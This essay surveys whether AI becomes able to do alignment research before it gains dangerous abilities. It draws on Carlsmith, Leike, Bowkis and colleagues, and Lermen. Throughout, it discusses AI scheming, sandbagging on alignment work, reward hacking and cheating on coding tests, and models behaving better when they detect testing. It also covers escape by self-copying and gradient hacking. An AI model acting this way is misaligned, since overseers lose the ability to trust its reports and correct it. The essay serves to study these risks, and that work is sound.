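# Uneven AI skills and whether alignment research ability arrives before dangerous abilities

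## What the ordering question asks

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and how to check that they do. Few people do it, and they work at human speed on systems that change every few months. A leading proposal is therefore to hand a growing share of the work to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. But an AI good enough to do alignment research will also be good at many other things, some of which may be dangerous. The research ability could come first, with time left to use it. The dangerous abilities could also come first, or the two could come so close together that the order hardly matters. The ordering question is which of these to expect.

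AI systems do not improve evenly across skills. If they did, we could make a good guess at whether they would become capable of alignment research or of serious harm first by asking which is easier for people.

### The jagged skill profile

A system with a jagged skill profile is far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others that people find no harder. The term "jagged frontier" comes from a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants, which Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) recounts. On a product-innovation exercise, consultants with GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, finished 12.2% more subtasks than those without it and worked about 25% faster. On a brand-strategy case where the decisive clue was in interview notes, consultants without AI got the answer right 84.5% of the time, compared with 70.6% for those with GPT-4 alone and 60% for those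 who also had a short lesson in prompting it.

GPT-4 is obsolete, but its successors are uneven too. The best-known attempt to measure AI ability on a human scale is *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a set of measurements that METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, keeps updating. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%, where length means the time a skilled person needs to do the task. METR times professionals on a large set of tasks, runs the AI agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can complete, not how long the AI can work unattended, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they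 complete.

The doubling time is how long it takes the best time horizon in a domain to double. Time horizons and doubling times together allow a crude comparison between domains. If AI's horizon in one domain is an eighth of its horizon in another, and both double at the same pace, the lagging domain stays three doublings behind. If the lagging domain's horizon doubles faster, it catches up.

METR's own tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and are self-contained, with success criteria that a program can check. Across all economically valuable tasks, METR expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude. For scale, an eight-hour task is about three orders of magnitude longer than a half-minute one. Agents also do worse on messier tasks, and their performance drops substantially when graders judge the whole piece of work instead of running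 an automatic test. Performance is uneven even within METR's suite. On tasks about as long as its 50% horizon, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on around a third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

The reason for this uneven profile is less clear. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that progress concentrates where training data and evaluation metrics are rich and stalls where they are thin. If that is right, one way to approach the ordering question is to ask how much training data each ability has and how clearly it can be scored. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which rates AI systems on ten domains of human cognition, adds the complication that strengths can hide weaknesses. A model that cannot keep learning after training can seem to have a memory by looking things up in documents, but the weakness shows in work that needs understanding built up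 over a long period, as research often does.

Some of the jaggedness may also come from measuring AI against people. People are good at recognising faces and bad at long division, so a scale based on what people find difficult could make almost any machine look uneven. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind survey of how AI might develop past human level, lists as an open question whether jaggedness is a fundamental property of AI or an artefact of comparing AI with people. It uses a theoretical measure of intelligence, the Legg-Hutter score, which averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks and gives the simpler ones more weight. With ideal algorithms, that score rises smoothly as computing power grows, even though any actual system's profile may look jagged next to human abilities.

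Uneven AI skills still matter for the ordering question even if the unevenness is an artefact of comparing AI with people, because both thresholds are defined relative to people. Alignment research ability has arrived when AI matches good human researchers, and a dangerous ability has arrived when AI can beat defences that people run.

### What counts as alignment research

"Alignment research" covers very different kinds of work, and AI may not become good at all of them at once. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people can judge its quality.

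Some of this research is what Carlsmith calls "number-go-up" work, which is judged by whether a clear, quantitative metric improved. One alignment example is reducing how often a model reward-hacks, meaning that it cheats to get a good score, such as by bypassing the tests on a piece of code instead of making the code work. A second kind, which he calls normal science, involves asking whether an experiment was well run, how to interpret the result, and what else it predicts. His examples include a 2025 study by Marks and colleagues, which tested whether different auditing techniques could detect a hidden objective in a language model. Carlsmith also puts mathematics in this category because there are strong methods for checking it.

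The remaining category is conceptual research, which people can judge mainly by thinking about it, because neither experiment nor formal proof can settle its claims in time. Carlsmith cites the 2019 paper "Risks from Learned Optimization" by Hubinger and colleagues, which analyses the possibility that training produces a model with an objective of its own. Researchers could run few experiments at the time to test whether the analysis was right.

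This sorting depends on how the work can be checked, not on how clever it is. Relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but it falls outside conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense because experiments and mathematics could test it. A topic can also change category. Researchers can now test hypotheses about deceptive AI that they could only argue about a few years ago.

Carlsmith is most worried about conceptual alignment research. People have a decent record of telling good biology from bad, but a much weaker one in philosophy or futurism, where disagreements persist for generations. He does not claim to know that conceptual research will be the harder kind to automate. He found the AI systems of 2025 already decent at philosophy, and feedback on an argument doesn't require lab work. Researchers also disagree about how much conceptual research alignment needs. Some treat it as nearly the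 only work that matters, and others as nearly irrelevant. Saying that AI "can do alignment research" therefore implies a view on how much conceptual work is needed.

In 2024, Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, drew a related distinction by placing tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, uses the same distinction. A crisp task has clear success criteria that experts agree on, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment. A fuzzy task has no clear evaluation criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. People can still train an AI on some fuzzy tasks. For example, it is hard to write down what makes a picture a picture of a bus, but people can tell, so they can train an AI on their judgments. The concern is fuzzy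 tasks that are also hard to supervise, meaning that human judgment of the result is systematically flawed. The paper's historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed light waves travelled through, despite the lack of evidence for it.

Number-go-up research sits roughly at the crisp end of Leike's spectrum and conceptual research at the fuzzy end, with normal science spread between them. The match is loose because tasks that look crisp involve judgment calls. In automated red teaming, for example, an AI agent probes another model for bad behaviour. The output may be a single failure rate, but the agent has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment, how to read an ambiguous transcript and how to present the outcome. Each decision affects how meaningful that rate is.

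Bowkis and colleagues argue that fuzzy tasks are more common in alignment research than in capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems more able whatever their use. A capabilities researcher trains a model, runs a benchmark, adjusts the training and repeats. An alignment researcher who wants to know whether a model will take a harmful action once deployed cannot safely deploy it to find out. They have to rely on indirect evidence from behavioural tests, signals from inside the model and experiments on weaker systems, and judging what that evidence implies is a fuzzy task.

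If AI skill follows data and clear scores, alignment research looks disadvantaged. But Carlsmith points out that alignment researchers can inspect and alter the AI systems they study almost at will, which neuroscientists cannot do with brains, and can run tests at computer speed. Many of their experiments also need much less computing power than capabilities experiments do. Capabilities research also involves more than raising scores, since someone must still choose and interpret the experiments.

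### What counts as dangerous

A hazardous capability is an ability that could cause large-scale harm, and the word "dangerous" runs together at least three of them.

One danger is that people misuse AI to break into computer systems, make biological weapons or manipulate public opinion. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI run that found and validated nearly a thousand Linux kernel flaws of the kind that let an ordinary user take control of a machine, and drafted patches for them. A defender would want both the flaws and the patches, but an attacker would need only the flaws. An AI that is being misused may be fully obeying its user, so only part of alignment research applies, chiefly work on keeping a model within its developer's limits when a user pushes against them.

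Another dangerous ability is speeding up capabilities research. This harms nobody directly, but it brings every other hazard closer and leaves less time to deal with them. Carlsmith describes a feedback loop in which more capable AI drives further progress in capabilities. Genewein and colleagues note that such a loop could in principle keep increasing the rate of growth, though they expect frictions to slow it at some point and say that nobody knows where.

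The last is escape from human control, which concerns what an AI could do on its own initiative: copy itself off its developer's computers, manipulate the people around it, or sabotage its assigned work. An AI could have these abilities without being inclined to use them. Bowkis and colleagues define scheming as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. A system with every skill it needs to escape but no hidden objective would be an excellent candidate for doing alignment research.

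Scheming also makes it harder to tell when alignment research ability has arrived. Carlsmith distinguishes an AI that cannot do top-level alignment research from one that can, but from which people fail to get that research safely. A scheming AI might deliberately do mediocre work, which researchers call sandbagging, and so would seem to lack an ability it already had.

Whether alignment research ability arrives before dangerous abilities depends on which danger one has in mind. Suppose that in the first year AI becomes able to break into well-defended networks for anyone who asks. In the second year it can run alignment experiments as well as a good human team, and in the third it could, if it tried, copy itself out of its developer's data centre and keep itself running. Two people could agree on all these dates and still disagree about whether danger came first, because one is thinking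 of misuse and the other of escape. The example doesn't settle the order for acceleration, since it doesn't say when AI could run capabilities experiments as well as it ran the alignment ones. And if the alignment work that mattered was conceptual, and AI became good at that only in the fourth year, then the ability to escape also came before the alignment ability that was needed.

### Why the order matters

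Safety work done by AI helps only if it is finished before it is needed. Carlsmith describes a capabilities loop and a second loop in which safe access to more capable AI makes people better at handling AI safely. If fast AI labour drives the capabilities loop while safety work still depends on a small number of humans, those humans will probably run out of time unless there is a deliberate slowdown. He is therefore interested in a milestone he calls, after Leike, an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), which is AI that safely does all the cognitive work of alignment research at or above the level of top human experts. Reaching it means the remaining work can go much faster, though it does not solve the alignment problem.

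Alignment research is finished only once it has been checked. In most sciences, later experiments expose mistakes that earlier ones missed. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment cannot count on this, because an overoptimistic safety assessment could lead a developer to deploy a misaligned system before anyone notices the error. The ability to do alignment research must therefore arrive far enough ahead of dangerous abilities to leave time to do the research, test it and put it to use. Carlsmith lists as a separate failure the case where people get AI that is good enough for the job but then have too little time, or give it too little computing power, money and staff.

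There are three main views on the order. Some people expect AI to become useful at alignment research while it is still too weak to do the kinds of harm that the research is meant to prevent. Others expect it to become useful too late, because the most important parts of alignment research need judgment that is hard to train and check, while dangerous abilities don't require such judgment. A third group doubts there will be a useful interval between the two, because the skills that would make an AI a good alignment researcher are much the same as those that would make it dangerous.

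## The view that alignment research ability comes early enough

People who expect AI to become useful at alignment research in time mostly build on a proposal that Jan Leike made while he was at OpenAI. In *Alignment MVP* (Leike, 2022), he argued that people may be unable to solve the whole alignment problem by themselves, but that they don't have to. They could instead build an AI system that is aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable ones. OpenAI set up a team to pursue this a year later. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, describes the team's plan to build a trustworthy, human-level AI alignment researcher and use it to solve the rest of the problem. The team gave itself four years to solve alignment for superintelligence, meaning AI far more able than the best human experts.

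The view's main defenders, Leike and Carlsmith, now work at Anthropic, which builds the systems in question. Carlsmith published the most detailed defence of the view some months before he left the funder Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025.

### A smaller target than superintelligence

Leike's proposal relies on the idea that evaluating work is often easier than producing it. He finds it much easier to tell whether an alignment idea is promising than to come up with one, and he asks what the best of a million ideas from a future language model would look like. The model would not need access to the open internet, and it would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, since it could work faster and try more things in parallel. Because alignment has more promising projects than people to run them, automation would let organisations make progress on alignment by buying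 computing power.

One objection is that people may be unable to tell a good alignment proposal from a bad one. Leike replies that the same inability would stop them from adopting good proposals by humans, so it is a problem for every plan. This is only partly right because, as Carlsmith points out, we usually have good evidence that a human colleague is trying to do good research, and we rely on it when we read their work. We may have no such evidence about an AI, so the same proposal could need much more checking if an AI wrote it.

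Carlsmith's alignment MVP is more demanding than Leike's, because it has to match top human experts, whereas Leike asked only for a system that speeds the research up. Carlsmith argues that it is still a better target than an aligned superintelligence. An aligned superintelligence would count as an alignment MVP, so building an MVP can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence. If people could align a superintelligence unaided, they could also do it with the help of MVPs, but they might be able to build an MVP without being able to align a superintelligence unaided. He notes that nobody expects humans to build superintelligence by hand either. People usually assume that humans will automate capabilities research and that the automated researchers will do the rest.

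This shows that the MVP is no harder than the full problem, but both could still be too hard. Nearly all the difficulty of aligning a superintelligence could already be present in the MVP, though Carlsmith doubts this because he expects superintelligence to bring problems of its own. He also doesn't assume that people would stop checking the work once they had an MVP, so its safety could still depend partly on human supervision.

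Leike says in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) that the target is in sight. Over 2025, Anthropic's model Claude went from writing some of his team's research code to writing almost all of it, and it took over most of the transcript reading. He expects many small improvements like these to add up to a human-level alignment researcher, which would let developers adapt their safeguards as they go. If he is right, AI will provide useful help with alignment research well before a full MVP exists.

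*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of superintelligence, argues that even less alignment ability is needed. Each generation of AI would only have to align a slightly more capable successor, rather than something vastly smarter than itself. The process could start with agents that reliably follow instructions on machine-learning research projects that take a human expert about a year. Developers would ask these agents to build a system that people can trust with two-year projects, and so on.

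The essay suggests that one-year agents could supervise a two-year successor if many of them graded each piece of its work. It also suggests letting the supervisors see answers that the successor has to work out, such as how past events turned out. A commenter objected that this assumes the hard part, which is checking that the first agents' alignment research does what they claim, and added that the Claude models of the time still cheated on one-hour programming tasks. The essay's author replied that trusting an agent with tasks much like those it trained on requires less than trusting it with unlimited power. That seems correct, but it leaves open whether developers can achieve even that limited trust.

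### The sweet spot

*Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* (Carlsmith, 2025) gives a simple model of what "early enough" means. The capability frontier is the most powerful AI a developer has built, and the safety range is the range of capability the developer knows how to make safe. The frontier has to stay below the top of the safety range all the way to superintelligence. AI labour can push up the frontier, but it can also extend the safety range or help people hold the frontier back. Carlsmith calls these last two uses "AI for AI safety".

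He defines a "sweet spot" for this project. Developers are in it when their AIs are producing a lot of useful, high-quality alignment research but can't do catastrophic harm, even by means that the research itself opens up. In the essay, he introduces the idea for the alarming case in which the AIs are scheming. Developers would then need checks that catch sabotage, ways to stop the AIs from holding back their best work, and security that blocks other routes to harm, such as an AI copying itself to outside computers. He thinks anyone heading for this situation should first look for a different plan and, if there isn't one, use the schemers only until the research makes it possible to rule scheming out.

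Whether developers are in the sweet spot depends on their security and how well they use the AI, as well as on the AI's skill. The same model might be able to escape from a badly guarded data centre but not from a well-guarded one, and one company might get good research out of it where another gets little. Developers can therefore widen the sweet spot by improving their security and making better use of the models they have. But the definition covers only harm that the AIs themselves could do, so a model in the sweet spot could still be able to help a human attacker cause a disaster.

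Carlsmith finds it plausible that the first AIs capable of top-level alignment research won't be schemers, especially if they arrive soon. In that case they would probably resemble the models of 2025, which he thought were very unlikely to be scheming. An AI also doesn't need long-term goals of its own to contribute to a field with long-term goals, since it could work on short, limited tasks.

### From experiments to arguments

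The plan for reaching an alignment MVP begins with research that people can check by experiment. Carlsmith thinks much alignment research is of this kind, and that people have a good record of judging experimental science. One of his examples is a 2025 study in which Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code and found that the models became misaligned in other ways too. Other researchers can repeat such an experiment, vary it and test rival explanations. Carlsmith expects automating this work to be about as hard as automating biology or physics. Anthropic (2026) has since used automated researchers to work on ten common alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

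Carlsmith next claims that large amounts of automated experimental work would improve the tools people need for judging conceptual research. Some of these tools use AI to help people evaluate work, an approach known as scalable oversight. In a debate, for example, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. Researchers can test whether this works by choosing a question whose answer they know and seeing whether the AI arguing for that answer persuades a judge who doesn't know it.

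He suggests similar tests for less tractable fields. Researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and see whether AI assistance helps those people spot them. To test forecasting, they could keep recent events out of an AI's training data and ask it to predict them. They could also simulate a small civilisation, have AIs forecast its future, and then run the simulation to check the forecasts.

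Researchers can also study how the AI produced the work. For example, if people can check physics problems only up to a certain difficulty, they can train an AI on the easiest ones and see whether it stays reliable on harder ones they can still check. This gives some evidence about how reliable it would be on problems they can't check. Researchers can also examine the AI's internal workings for signs that it is trying to deceive them.

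Carlsmith argues that using AI to automate conceptual research before people have done much of it themselves need not be circular, since people could build an AI that does physics without first making great advances in physics. He is cautiously optimistic that an alignment MVP requires no major conceptual advance that experiments can't check. Some conceptual work would remain, since someone has to combine the experimental results into an argument that the MVP is safe to use.

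In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues applied the plan to one of its own components. They had AI agents research how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, an experimental stand-in for people supervising AI smarter than themselves. They conclude that automating research with a measurable outcome is already practical, and that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would let automation spread to research without a measurable outcome.

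The plan's main weakness is the step from questions with known answers to questions without them. In every test Carlsmith proposes, somebody knows the answer or can find it out. A method that helps people find planted mistakes might not help them find a mistake nobody has thought of. A scheming AI could also behave well on everything people can check, which would make the tests of reliability misleading. Carlsmith also suspects that scalable oversight has limits. A large team of ordinary online workers probably couldn't evaluate new work in string theory, no matter how they divided the task or how many AI debates they watched. He takes some comfort in knowing that an alignment MVP only has to match top human experts, so those experts would be judging something close to a peer.

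Leike reports that Anthropic directed its scalable oversight research at hard fuzzy tasks for much of 2025 and made little progress, for reasons it doesn't fully understand. He thinks automated research can advance anyway. Models could try many ideas, including ones that a researcher with good taste would reject, then filter the findings and repeat the most interesting experiments. People might have to keep making the decisions that require taste, but these take up only a very small part of his team's research time.

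How much that helps depends on how much of the work the part makes up. If such decisions took up a tenth of the time, automating everything else would make the research at most ten times faster. That would be enormous by ordinary standards, but it might not be enough if capabilities research, which has clearer measures of success, speeds up by more.

### Commercial pressure

Companies have their own reasons to get better at judging AI's work. Models already cheat on the kinds of coding tasks that make up capabilities research, and a sycophantic model could encourage a company's mistaken plan for building more powerful AI. Carlsmith infers that evaluation problems will slow capabilities research too, and that companies will work hard to solve them. Companies have the same incentive in drug discovery and product design, where the quality of an idea may take years to show. If they learn to automate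 fuzzy research in biology, much of what they learn should carry over to alignment.

Carlsmith gives three reasons why this is only partly reassuring. A company can restart a failed training run, but it may not get a second chance after relying on a flawed safety assessment. Capabilities research also has more numerical measures to optimise, so a company could automate much of it without solving the harder evaluation problems that alignment research raises. Finally, a scheming AI might do honest work on capabilities and sabotage only the alignment research.

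Help from the other sciences may come too late. Once AI can accelerate its own development, companies may devote most of their AI labour to that and automate biology only when little time remains. They might also never learn to evaluate fuzzy research directly, and instead train models on crisp tasks until general ability carries over to fuzzy ones. Carlsmith notes that this might take much more powerful models, which would be more likely to scheme. Commercial pressure is a reason to expect evaluation to improve eventually, but not a reason to expect alignment research ability to arrive before dangerous abilities.

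Leike doesn't claim that AI will be able to do alignment research before it can speed up capabilities research. In his 2022 proposal he wrote that empirical alignment research consists mostly of the same activities as other machine-learning research, and that by the time AI made significant contributions to alignment, it might already be automating machine-learning research too. He argued that this would probably happen anyway, so working on an alignment MVP would not change the overall rate of AI progress. That answers the objection that his plan makes matters worse, but on his account the two abilities would still arrive at about the same time.

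His critics expect alignment research to fall behind capabilities research. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* cites Soares's point that some necessary parts of alignment research may be very hard to speed up in calendar time, even if AI accelerates others. Lermen, in *Where does the race to automate AI research end?* (2026), argues that automation will speed up capabilities more than alignment.

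### What a rogue AI would need

Carlsmith also has an argument that doesn't depend on what companies want. Suppose an AI escapes human control and takes power. It will probably eventually want more capable AI systems to work for it, and it would then have its own alignment problem, because those systems might turn on it as it turned on people. Carlsmith expects that any AI able to cause a loss of control would also be able to do top-level alignment research. He concludes that somebody will probably have AI capable of serving as an alignment MVP for at least some period before control is lost.

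If the argument works, the date *A* when AI can first do top-level alignment research is no later than the date *C* when it can first take control. For the view to hold, *C* − *A* must also be at least *W*, the time people need to do the research, check it and put it to use. The argument is consistent with a gap of two years, two weeks or nothing, and some researchers deny that there is any useful gap. Carlsmith accepts that how early the ability arrives "can still matter a lot".

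Even the claim that *A* is no later than *C* is open to doubt. A rogue AI would eventually need to solve alignment, but possibly not until long after taking power. It could take over by breaking into computer systems and manipulating people, rely on copies of itself, and put off building successors until it had learned how to control them. It could also build successors too soon and lose control of them. Carlsmith says in a footnote that this would leave people no better off.

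The argument relies on the assumption that an AI good enough to take control would also be good at research. This is reasonable if taking control means defeating organised human resistance and holding on to power, which would probably require long-term planning and a good deal of science. It is much less convincing for an AI that only copies itself out of a data centre and keeps running, because if AI skills are uneven, an AI could be superhuman at breaking into computers and still mediocre at alignment research.

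An AI that is able to do alignment research also won't necessarily use that ability, since an AI that is ready to take control may be just the kind that sandbags on this research. Most of Carlsmith's essay is about how to get around this problem.

The argument doesn't apply to misuse, because someone who uses AI to design a pathogen or attack a power grid doesn't need to align a successor, and neither does the AI that helps them. A reader could consistently accept everything Carlsmith says about rogue AI and still expect catastrophic misuse to become possible years before an alignment MVP.

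### What the view requires besides ability

Even if AI becomes capable of alignment research early, people could still fail to benefit. Training data is one obstacle, since alignment is a young field with few experts to give feedback and few examples of excellent work, and the experts disagree about which examples are excellent. Leike suggests collecting training data specifically for research taste. Developers would also have to build tools and training environments for this work, which takes staff and attention that could go to products.

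Computing power could also become a constraint. Many alignment experiments need little compute, but Carlsmith warns that this may not last. If the usual way of pre-training a model (the long first stage of training, usually on internet text) produced schemers, researchers would have to try other forms of pre-training, and the compute needed would rise quickly. Human effort would still matter. Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck to move from proposing and running experiments to designing evaluations that automated researchers can't game. In 2022, a commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, the Alignment Forum's copy of Leike's proposal, rated getting good alignment research out of early AI as about as important as people doing the research themselves.

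*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* describes a scenario with 10,000 copies of the most competent and trustworthy researchers running at ten times human speed. They would do 100,000 researcher-years of work in a year. But extra copies don't help when each step depends on the result of the one before, so a year would bring only ten years of progress on such work. Experiments that take a fixed time to run would reduce this further. The essay acknowledges that too little time for such sequential work is a plausible problem, and suggests that the AIs might help to arrange a short pause.

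Carlsmith thinks some restraint on capabilities is extremely important even if people build an alignment MVP. Automating alignment research would shorten the time developers have to hold back, but trying to do all of that research in the middle of an intelligence explosion, when AI is rapidly improving AI, would be extremely dangerous. Even before it solves any alignment problems, automated research could produce evidence of danger that persuades people to slow down.

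A 2025 essay on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog argues that competition, weak regulation and the benefits of powerful AI mean researchers can't count on having years to find a definitive solution before they start using early human-level systems for safety research. These pressures make automated alignment research necessary, but they also shorten the time available for it. People disagree about how much of this is under human control. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks existential risk from misalignment could be as low as 7% with significant investment in safety and the political will for international coordination.

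## The view that alignment research ability comes too late

People who expect alignment research ability to come too late mostly accept that AI will become good at research, but they think it will first become good at research whose results are easy to score. That describes capabilities research much better than alignment research. By the time anyone could rely on AI for the judgments behind a claim that a system is safe, AI would already have sped up its own development and might be able to escape human control. In the terms of the last section, *A* would come late and *W*, the time needed to make use of it, would be long.

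### Convincing research that is wrong

Bowkis and colleagues give the most detailed argument for this worry. They imagine a developer that builds a series of increasingly capable agents. Copies of each agent work with human researchers to align its successor. The work ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the successor is not scheming. If that probability is high enough, the developer deploys the successor, which then helps to assess the next agent.

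This plan fails if the first agent is scheming and sabotages the research. It also fails if nobody finds a way to align the next agent, though in that case people at least know they have failed. Bowkis and colleagues argue that even if the agents aren't scheming and the research seems to be going well, the assessment could be badly wrong without anyone noticing.

Researchers can measure only proxies for how a highly capable agent would behave once deployed, and someone has to judge what the results imply. If human judgment on such questions is systematically flawed, an agent trained on human ratings will learn the flaws, and its reviewers will tend to miss the same mistakes.

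At first, people would do most of this judging. Agents would tune models against metrics and build test environments, while people chose the questions and put together the assessment. Later, agents would invent the metrics and write the assessments, and people would act more like a funding body reviewing the results of its grants. An agent could therefore be very useful early on, as Leike expects, and still be unfit to assess whether a system is safe.

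*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note that a member of the UK AI Security Institute wrote for its alignment team, explains why alignment researchers may be unable to correct bad judgments by trial and error. There is often a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. For example, giving a new drug to patients tests it directly but may kill some of them, while testing it in a petri dish is safe but may give misleading results.

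Capabilities researchers have many options between these extremes. A company that wants an AI to make money can start it on a virtual trading account, move it to a real one, and eventually let it try to raise the value of a whole firm by any legal means. Mistakes get more expensive at each stage, but a reckless company could still learn from them. Researchers can eventually use benchmark scores to answer even a vague question, such as whether a research idea is any good. But the direct test of whether a superintelligence is aligned is to deploy it, and if it is misaligned, there may be no second attempt.

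This is less of a problem if each model is only slightly more capable than the last, because failures in one then give some warning about the next. A commenter on the note was reassured that companies now release models more often, with smaller gaps in capability between them. But smaller gaps help only if misalignment can be detected while it is still harmless. A model that behaves well until it is powerful enough that it no longer needs to would not give that warning, even if the gaps were small.

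### Why AI's mistakes may be harder to spot

Human research also contains many errors, so the argument depends on AI's errors being worse. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to think they would be.

The most important factor is training pressure. Suppose reviewers catch nine in ten careless mistakes but only one in ten subtle ones. Training that penalises the mistakes reviewers catch will make careless mistakes rare but barely reduce subtle ones. A review that finds nothing wrong is then weaker evidence of sound work than it was before, because the remaining mistakes are mostly the kind reviewers miss.

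AI may also make mistakes that no person would make and no reviewer would think to look for. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. A reviewer who saw the filename could easily fix it. But models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so wording that looks innocent to a person could also reveal the test.

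A third worry is that aligning a superintelligence may require arguments that people can't follow, because they use concepts that people don't have. Agents that share weights and training data are also likely to make the same mistakes, so a second agent's agreement is weaker evidence than a second person's.

Finally, AI agents could produce far more text than people could read. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, estimates that ten thousand agents, each producing a thousand tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, would produce about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full-time would read about a hundred million words a day, roughly one ten-thousandth as much. If the number of agents grew with the world's AI computing capacity, which doubles about every seven months, the ratio of tokens produced to words read would reach about a million to one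 in four years.

These figures make the problem look somewhat worse than it is, since nobody follows every thought a human colleague has either, and research results are much shorter than the work behind them. But someone has to decide what is worth reading. If an AI writes the summaries, people depend on its judgment about what matters, which is one of the judgments they were trying to check.

Readers who know all this would presumably discount research by AI. That lowers the risk of false confidence but also makes the research less useful, because a thousand papers that nobody quite trusts may influence a careful reader less than ten good ones. A commenter on *Why I don't believe Superalignment will work*, an earlier post by Lermen, thought the best argument against the plan was that telling good alignment research from research that merely looks good takes a lot of skilled human labour,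 both to train the AI and to check its output. The commenter guessed that automation was unlikely to speed up alignment research more than threefold, and might even slow it down if mistakes got through.

This is mostly a prediction. Bowkis and colleagues point out that current models already oversell incomplete work and write convincing but false proofs, though they accept that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. They expect errors to become harder to catch as people give agents work that is harder to verify.

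### Evidence that fails together

An assessment can also be wrong even when every paper behind it is sound. Each paper leaves some uncertainty, and someone has to combine the papers into a single probability. If they don't realise that the uncertainties are related, they will be far too confident in the result.

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the size of the effect. Suppose the odds that a new agent is scheming start at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. Ten papers then each report evidence that is three times as likely if the agent is not scheming as if it is. If the papers are independent, each one divides the odds by three:

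(1/4) ÷ 3¹⁰ ≈ 0.000004

That leaves about a 4 in a million chance that the agent is scheming. But if all ten papers rely so heavily on one assumption that together they provide no more evidence than any one of them, the odds fall only once, to 1 to 12, a probability of about 8%.

Even partial dependence matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false, and that if it is, the papers would look equally reassuring whether or not the agents were scheming. Then the probability of scheming can't fall below about 2.4%, even if the agents write another thousand papers of the same kind. Testing the assumption itself would help.

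Bowkis and colleagues describe a similar case, in which ten papers all assume that a particular theory of how AI agents behave is right. Papers can also be connected by shared methods, biases that human reviewers have in common, and the agents' shared training. People can easily see that two papers used the same tool for reading a model's internal activity, but they are less likely to see that both papers would fail if the new agent learned to manipulate its own training, known as gradient hacking. If that happened, every paper that had ruled out gradient hacking would become unreliable at once.

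People could avoid the problem by relying on a few decisive papers instead of a large body of work, but someone would have to choose the papers. If an agent chose them, people would have to trust its choice. Engineers who write safety cases for other technologies sometimes draw a Bayesian network, a diagram of how much each claim depends on the others. This should help with connections that people have thought of, but it would leave out any others, which may be the dangerous ones.

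### Training AI to make judgments that people can't check

If human approval is a bad guide, developers need another way to train agents for this work. One option is to train them on a related task that is easier to check and hope the skill carries over. For example, if developers want an agent that can design experiments to reveal whether a model is being honest, they could train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests. This might teach it a good deal about why models behave as they do. But if those tests measure honesty badly, the agent will learn to predict misleading results. And without an independent way to judge the experiments it designs, developers can't tell whether the skill carried over.

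Optimists sometimes point out that models have become good at writing, which is a fuzzy task like alignment research. Bowkis and colleagues reply that writing was easy to supervise because people can usually tell good writing from bad. Progress in writing is therefore weak evidence about tasks where people's judgment is unreliable.

The other option is scalable oversight, which often means splitting a hard question into easier ones that people can answer. Some of these will still need judgment, such as how much researchers can infer about the agent they are about to deploy from an experiment on a deliberately flawed model. Splitting the question is still worthwhile if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues say nobody knows how often that holds in alignment research. Combining the answers is also hard. The argument in a standard AI debate is a chain of deductions,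 which the judge can reject by finding one bad step, but the parts of a safety assessment are probabilities that depend on one another, and no existing method combines them well.

If top human experts are wrong in the same direction, matching them is not enough. This weakens the comfort Carlsmith takes in an alignment MVP only having to match those experts. But the experts would have made the same mistakes without AI. The argument shows that automated alignment research could fail while seeming to succeed, and gives some reasons to think this is more likely than with human research. It doesn't show that people would do better on their own, or that AI will become good at alignment research late.

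### Why capabilities research may go faster

The claim that alignment research ability comes too late requires a comparison with capabilities research, as well as evidence that alignment research is hard. Capabilities research has more numerical measures of success, and Lermen argues that these are also harder for a model to fake. For example, a model might pass a test of honesty by pretending to be honest, but it has to solve a hard mathematics problem to get it right. He also thinks alignment researchers have to settle conceptual questions that capabilities researchers don't face, such as what an AI should do when two people it works for give it conflicting instructions.

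Some models can recognise when they are being tested, which makes tests easier to fake. Anthropic looked for this awareness in its Mythos Preview model using probes, which read a model's internal activity. Lermen reports that the probes detected it in about 29% of transcripts, although the model's output mentioned it in only about 1%. When researchers suppressed the corresponding internal signal, misaligned behaviour rose modestly, so some of the model's good behaviour in those tests may have depended on this awareness.

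Lermen overstates the contrast when he says models can't fake high performance, since agents often cheat on coding tests. But users will soon find out if a program doesn't work, whereas a model that cheats on a test of its intentions might not be caught until it acts on them.

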